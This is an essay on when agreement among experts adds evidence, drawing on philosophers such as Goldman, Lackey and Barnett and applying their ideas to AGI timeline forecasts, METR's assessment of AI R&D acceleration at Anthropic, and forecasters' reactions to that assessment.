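| Judges separately and is equally reliable | 70% | 30% | 84% |

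The checker adds almost as much as someone who worked alone, even though all his answers began as someone else's. Goldman allowed for both kinds of contribution. A second expert can bypass the first completely, for example by running a separate experiment. Or he can listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and find that those objections fail.

A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Goldman's example was creationism. He wouldn't find it more credible if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thought creationists depended more on their opinion leaders.

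### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepted that counting heads is often a bad idea but argued that dependent opinions can sometimes add something. In his example, as Alves and Posselt retell it in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists.

Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. If he answers "yes" to a question, her probability that the answer is "yes" rises from 50% to 70%. She then learns that a colleague who never looked at the evidence has adopted his view. This colleague adopts the views of good forecasters 90% of the time and of bad ones 30% of the time. Her probability of "yes" rises to 80%, because she now has more reason to think the forecaster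 is good. More colleagues who chose him separately would raise it further, but never above 90%, the probability she would assign if she knew he was good.

Coady also objected that Goldman's calculation treats the probabilities as fixed, although a reader may revise them as she learns who trusts whom. But this example is compatible with Goldman's test. As far as the reader can tell, the colleague would adopt the forecaster's view 69% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Coady is right, though, that people can pass the test without examining the evidence. People who defer to Cotra on AGI timelines may therefore add a little evidence, if they can tell good forecasters from bad ones.

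Jennifer Lackey made a related argument, which Barnett discusses. She distinguished parroting from what she called autonomous dependence, in which a person considers how reliable the source is, watches for contrary evidence, and compares the claim with what they already know. Someone who relies on a source like this can add support even if their belief rests entirely on the source's word. Lackey agreed that someone who just parrots a source adds nothing, but she thought this was because they aren't thinking rationally, so we don't need a special rule about dependence to explain it.

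Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, also criticised the view that an expert's word should replace a listener's own reasons. Joseph Raz had defended it by pointing out that someone who defers completely to a better judge makes only as many mistakes as that judge, while someone who mixes in her own opinion makes more. Lackey replied that a listener who defers completely has no way to reject an obviously false claim, such as a claim by a pastor she trusts on morality that women are morally inferior to men. Even if Raz is right about what is best for the listener, complete deference makes her useless as a check on the judge, because she repeats all of the judge's mistakes.

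Filtering also fails if everyone uses the same bad filter. Coady argued that rumours often become more credible as they spread, because people are less likely to pass on a rumour they find implausible. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book, answered that people find a claim plausible when it fits their other beliefs, so a group with shared false beliefs will pass on rumours that fit those beliefs. Alexandra accepted that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, since the people who hear them have a stake in the truth and some of them can check. AGI forecasters can also check a claim about what an AI model did last week, but they can't yet check a claim about 2030, so a shared preference for early or late dates could determine which arguments they pass on.

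### Whether the reader could have predicted the agreement

Barnett's test is whether a reader who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. If so, the second adds no evidence. This can happen even if nobody copied anybody. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people use the same method to tell whether a chick is male. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. A reader should be 90% confident in the answer whether they hear it from one of these people or from all of them.

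In an example from Alves and Posselt, two experts separately read the same new book in their field and both accept its conclusion. A novice who hears from both has more reason to accept it than if she had heard from only one, because each expert assessed the book with her own expertise. This is compatible with the earlier example, because the method there determines the answer, while the experts had to judge the book for themselves. METR's chart is more like the book, because forecasters have to use judgment to get a date from it.

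However, an opinion can be unpredictable and still add no useful information. Barnett imagined a student who rolls a die and copies his classmate's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answer is unpredictable, and usually right if the classmate's is, but someone who has already seen the classmate's answer learns from it only whether he rolled a six. A forecaster's mood can likewise make her date harder to predict without making it more informative about when AGI will arrive.

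### Agreement that rules out a mistake

Climate scientists face a similar problem, because computer models that predict the same change in the climate often share equations, simplifications and even code. In 2011, the philosopher Wendy Parker concluded that when the climate models of the time agreed on an interesting prediction, their agreement alone didn't show that the prediction was likely to be true, or even justify much more confidence in it. Her conclusion was about agreement between models, and there is other evidence that the climate is warming.

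In 2018 another philosopher, Jonah Schupbach, proposed that an agreeing result adds support for a claim if it could have distinguished the claim from a particular rival explanation of the earlier results. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water and wondered whether they moved because they were alive. Testing pollen from more kinds of flowers wouldn't have settled this. Brown tried powdered minerals, which also jiggled, and so ruled out life as the explanation.

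For example, suppose AI benchmark scores rise. A reader gives a 50% chance that AI progress has really sped up, a 40% chance that companies have merely tuned their models to the benchmarks, and a 10% chance that some common cause would make both scores and revenue look better than AI's real abilities. Another forecaster who cites the same scores doesn't help her choose between these explanations. She then learns that AI revenue is also growing faster, which she thinks had an 80% chance of happening under real progress or the common cause, but only a 20% chance under benchmark tuning. Her probability of real progress rises to 71%, and benchmark tuning falls to 14%. The common cause also rises, from 10% to 14%, because she considers faster revenue growth as likely under it as under real progress.

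Combined revenue can also mislead. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 in 2026. This rate could have risen even if no company had sped up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen towards ten as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Forecasters can rule this out only by looking at each company separately, no matter how many of them cite the combined figure.

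### Questions to ask about AGI forecasts

Most readers don't know how likely a forecaster would have been to agree if the claim were false, but they can ask more practical questions.

If each forecaster wrote down a date before the group discussed the question, the discussion can't explain their agreement. But people who have worked together for years may still choose the same date because they settled most of the arguments long ago. Agreement after a discussion is sometimes stronger evidence than agreement before it, if people used the discussion to look for mistakes.

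A forecaster's past behaviour helps show whether she could have disagreed. If she has often rejected her colleagues' conclusions and given good reasons, she probably didn't accept this one automatically. But a record of disagreement isn't enough by itself, because people can disagree at random, like the student with the die. They can also argue in public for years about one part of a forecast and never question another.

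If forecasters give different reasons, a single mistake is less likely to explain their agreement. But people sometimes choose a date first and look for reasons afterwards, and different reasons can come from the same source. Reasons can also conflict. Suppose two forecasters expect AGI by 2032, one because computing power is growing fast and the other because algorithms are improving fast, and each thinks progress in the other's area has stalled. A reader who trusts them equally has a reason to doubt both arguments.

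A forecaster can also redo her forecast as if she had never seen one of her sources. If her date moves from 2032 to 2034 without METR's chart, a fault in the chart would have little effect on her forecast. If it moves to 2045, her agreement with other people who use the chart is no more reliable than the chart. But she can't fully forget the chart, and her remaining sources may rely on it, as the AI Futures Model does. And if her date barely changes whichever source she leaves out, she might have given the same date whatever the evidence was.

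Finally, readers can compare how forecasters react to the same news. If they all change their forecasts by the same amount, either the news leaves little room for judgment or they all interpret it the same way. Different changes suggest that they judged the news separately, but may reflect only different starting points, because someone who already expected the news has no reason to change their forecast. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is a good test case because many forecasters responded to it within days.

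### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. They had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training and staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

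METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

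When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would make its progress since then look too fast, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Relying on the 1.9 figure means assuming the earlier scores are right.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers have to rely on METR's account of evidence they can't check, so it matters whether METR would have reached a different conclusion if that evidence had been weaker.

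Its record suggests that it would. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's staff also disagree among themselves. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

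METR's estimate is a better check on how Anthropic interprets its data than on the data. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. So METR and Anthropic largely agreed about the number and differed over how to describe it. Because METR used Anthropic's figures, an error in them could make both estimates wrong.

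### How the AI Futures forecasters responded

Five days later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published new forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly defined as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. They still differed about what would follow, with probabilities ranging from 35% to 65% that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

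They estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. One way to get this number is to attribute 80% of a doubling to AI, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. In August, the AI Futures Model's probability of a figure of 1.7 or more by November had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

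The authors then estimated when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
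| Tom Davidson's simple model, if improvements in software alone can sustain rapid progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

These methods could have given dates decades apart, so their agreement to within about a year and a half is informative. But several of the methods share inputs. The filtered simulations use METR's estimate directly, and both METR's data and the automation chart came from Anthropic.

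The February date needs the most caution. It comes from the same model, keeping only the simulated futures that fit what METR found, even though the model had given that result a very low probability. The remaining simulations are a good guide if an unlikely outcome simply happened to occur, but if the model's structure is wrong, they have the same flaw. The paper investigates the cause and reaches no firm conclusion. Requiring the simulations to also match an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later.

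METR's report is therefore the main new evidence about AI here. It included scores from internal models the public hadn't seen, and conclusions based on documents that no outsider could read. The six authors' agreement can't confirm METR's estimate, because they took it as an input. At most, it shows that six knowledgeable people found METR credible, which adds little for a reader who already trusts METR. Their own contribution was to derive a date from an estimate of the current pace.

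Suppose METR's report has moved a reader from 10% to 40% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Her 40% is an average, because she thinks a perfect interpreter of the report would be equally likely to say 60% or 20%. If each author has a 70% chance of interpreting it correctly, learning that one author favours 2027 should move her to 48%. Learning that six do should move her to almost 60% if they judged separately, but only to 48% if they effectively made a single judgment. With these numbers, METR's report accounts for 30 percentage points and the authors' judgments for between 8 and 20.

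Several facts suggest that she should stay near the lower end. The six wrote the forecasts together, use a common model, and named the same report as their biggest single influence. But Lifland and Kokotajlo have disagreed by years for most of the time they have worked together, so neither simply adopts the other's dates. In April, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, was still mid-2030. He therefore seems to have moved further than Kokotajlo, as we would expect if strong evidence had reached two people with different starting points. He would also have moved further if he had deferred to Kokotajlo, so it would help to know what each of them thought on 5 November, before they had discussed the report.

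Without METR's report, there would still be the automation chart, which points to late 2027, and workers' reports of how much AI helps them, which point to mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than Kokotajlo's August median, so the forecasts might still have moved some way. Without any data from Anthropic, the case for 2027 would probably be much weaker.

### Readers who judged the report differently

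Other people's reactions to METR's report suggest how much room for judgment it left. Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor changes to his views in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He said he had already made the major ones because people inside the AI companies had been warning about this publicly. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He thought anyone who changed their mind a lot in November had made a mistake before then.

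His reaction differed from that of the AI Futures forecasters mainly because he started from a different position. He had reached his view before METR's report, so the report can't be why he agrees with them that AI could soon take over its own development. But he relied on what AI companies had said about themselves, so his evidence partly overlaps with METR's.

Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and noted that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right, three groups of careful forecasters who often disagree all underestimated the speedup. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt was about right and AI Futures has revised its estimate too far.

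Mowshowitz conceded that the public models' scores alone could fit an unchanged rate of progress, apart from one jump when Anthropic released its Mythos model. The case for a continuing acceleration depends heavily on the internal models, which outsiders can't test. Before METR's report, Todd had suggested that a fluke or a one-off increase in computing power might explain an apparent acceleration. Agreement among people who all accept the internal scores does little to rule out either explanation.

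After the report, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how far it had automated its own research and found that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. AI Futures got almost the same date from Anthropic's automation chart. Todd wasn't one of the six, so his result is some check on how they extended the trend. But he appears to have used the same data, so his result can't show whether Anthropic measured automation correctly.

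Tadepalli, by contrast, rejected the step from METR's findings to superintelligence in 2027. He and the six AI Futures forecasters could both be right, because superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. Still, a competent reader could accept METR's estimate and refuse to extend it as far as others did. No one could have deduced the group's 2027 forecasts from METR's report alone, so by Barnett's test their agreement adds something to the report. It adds much less than six separate judgments would, because the six worked out together how far to extend the estimate.
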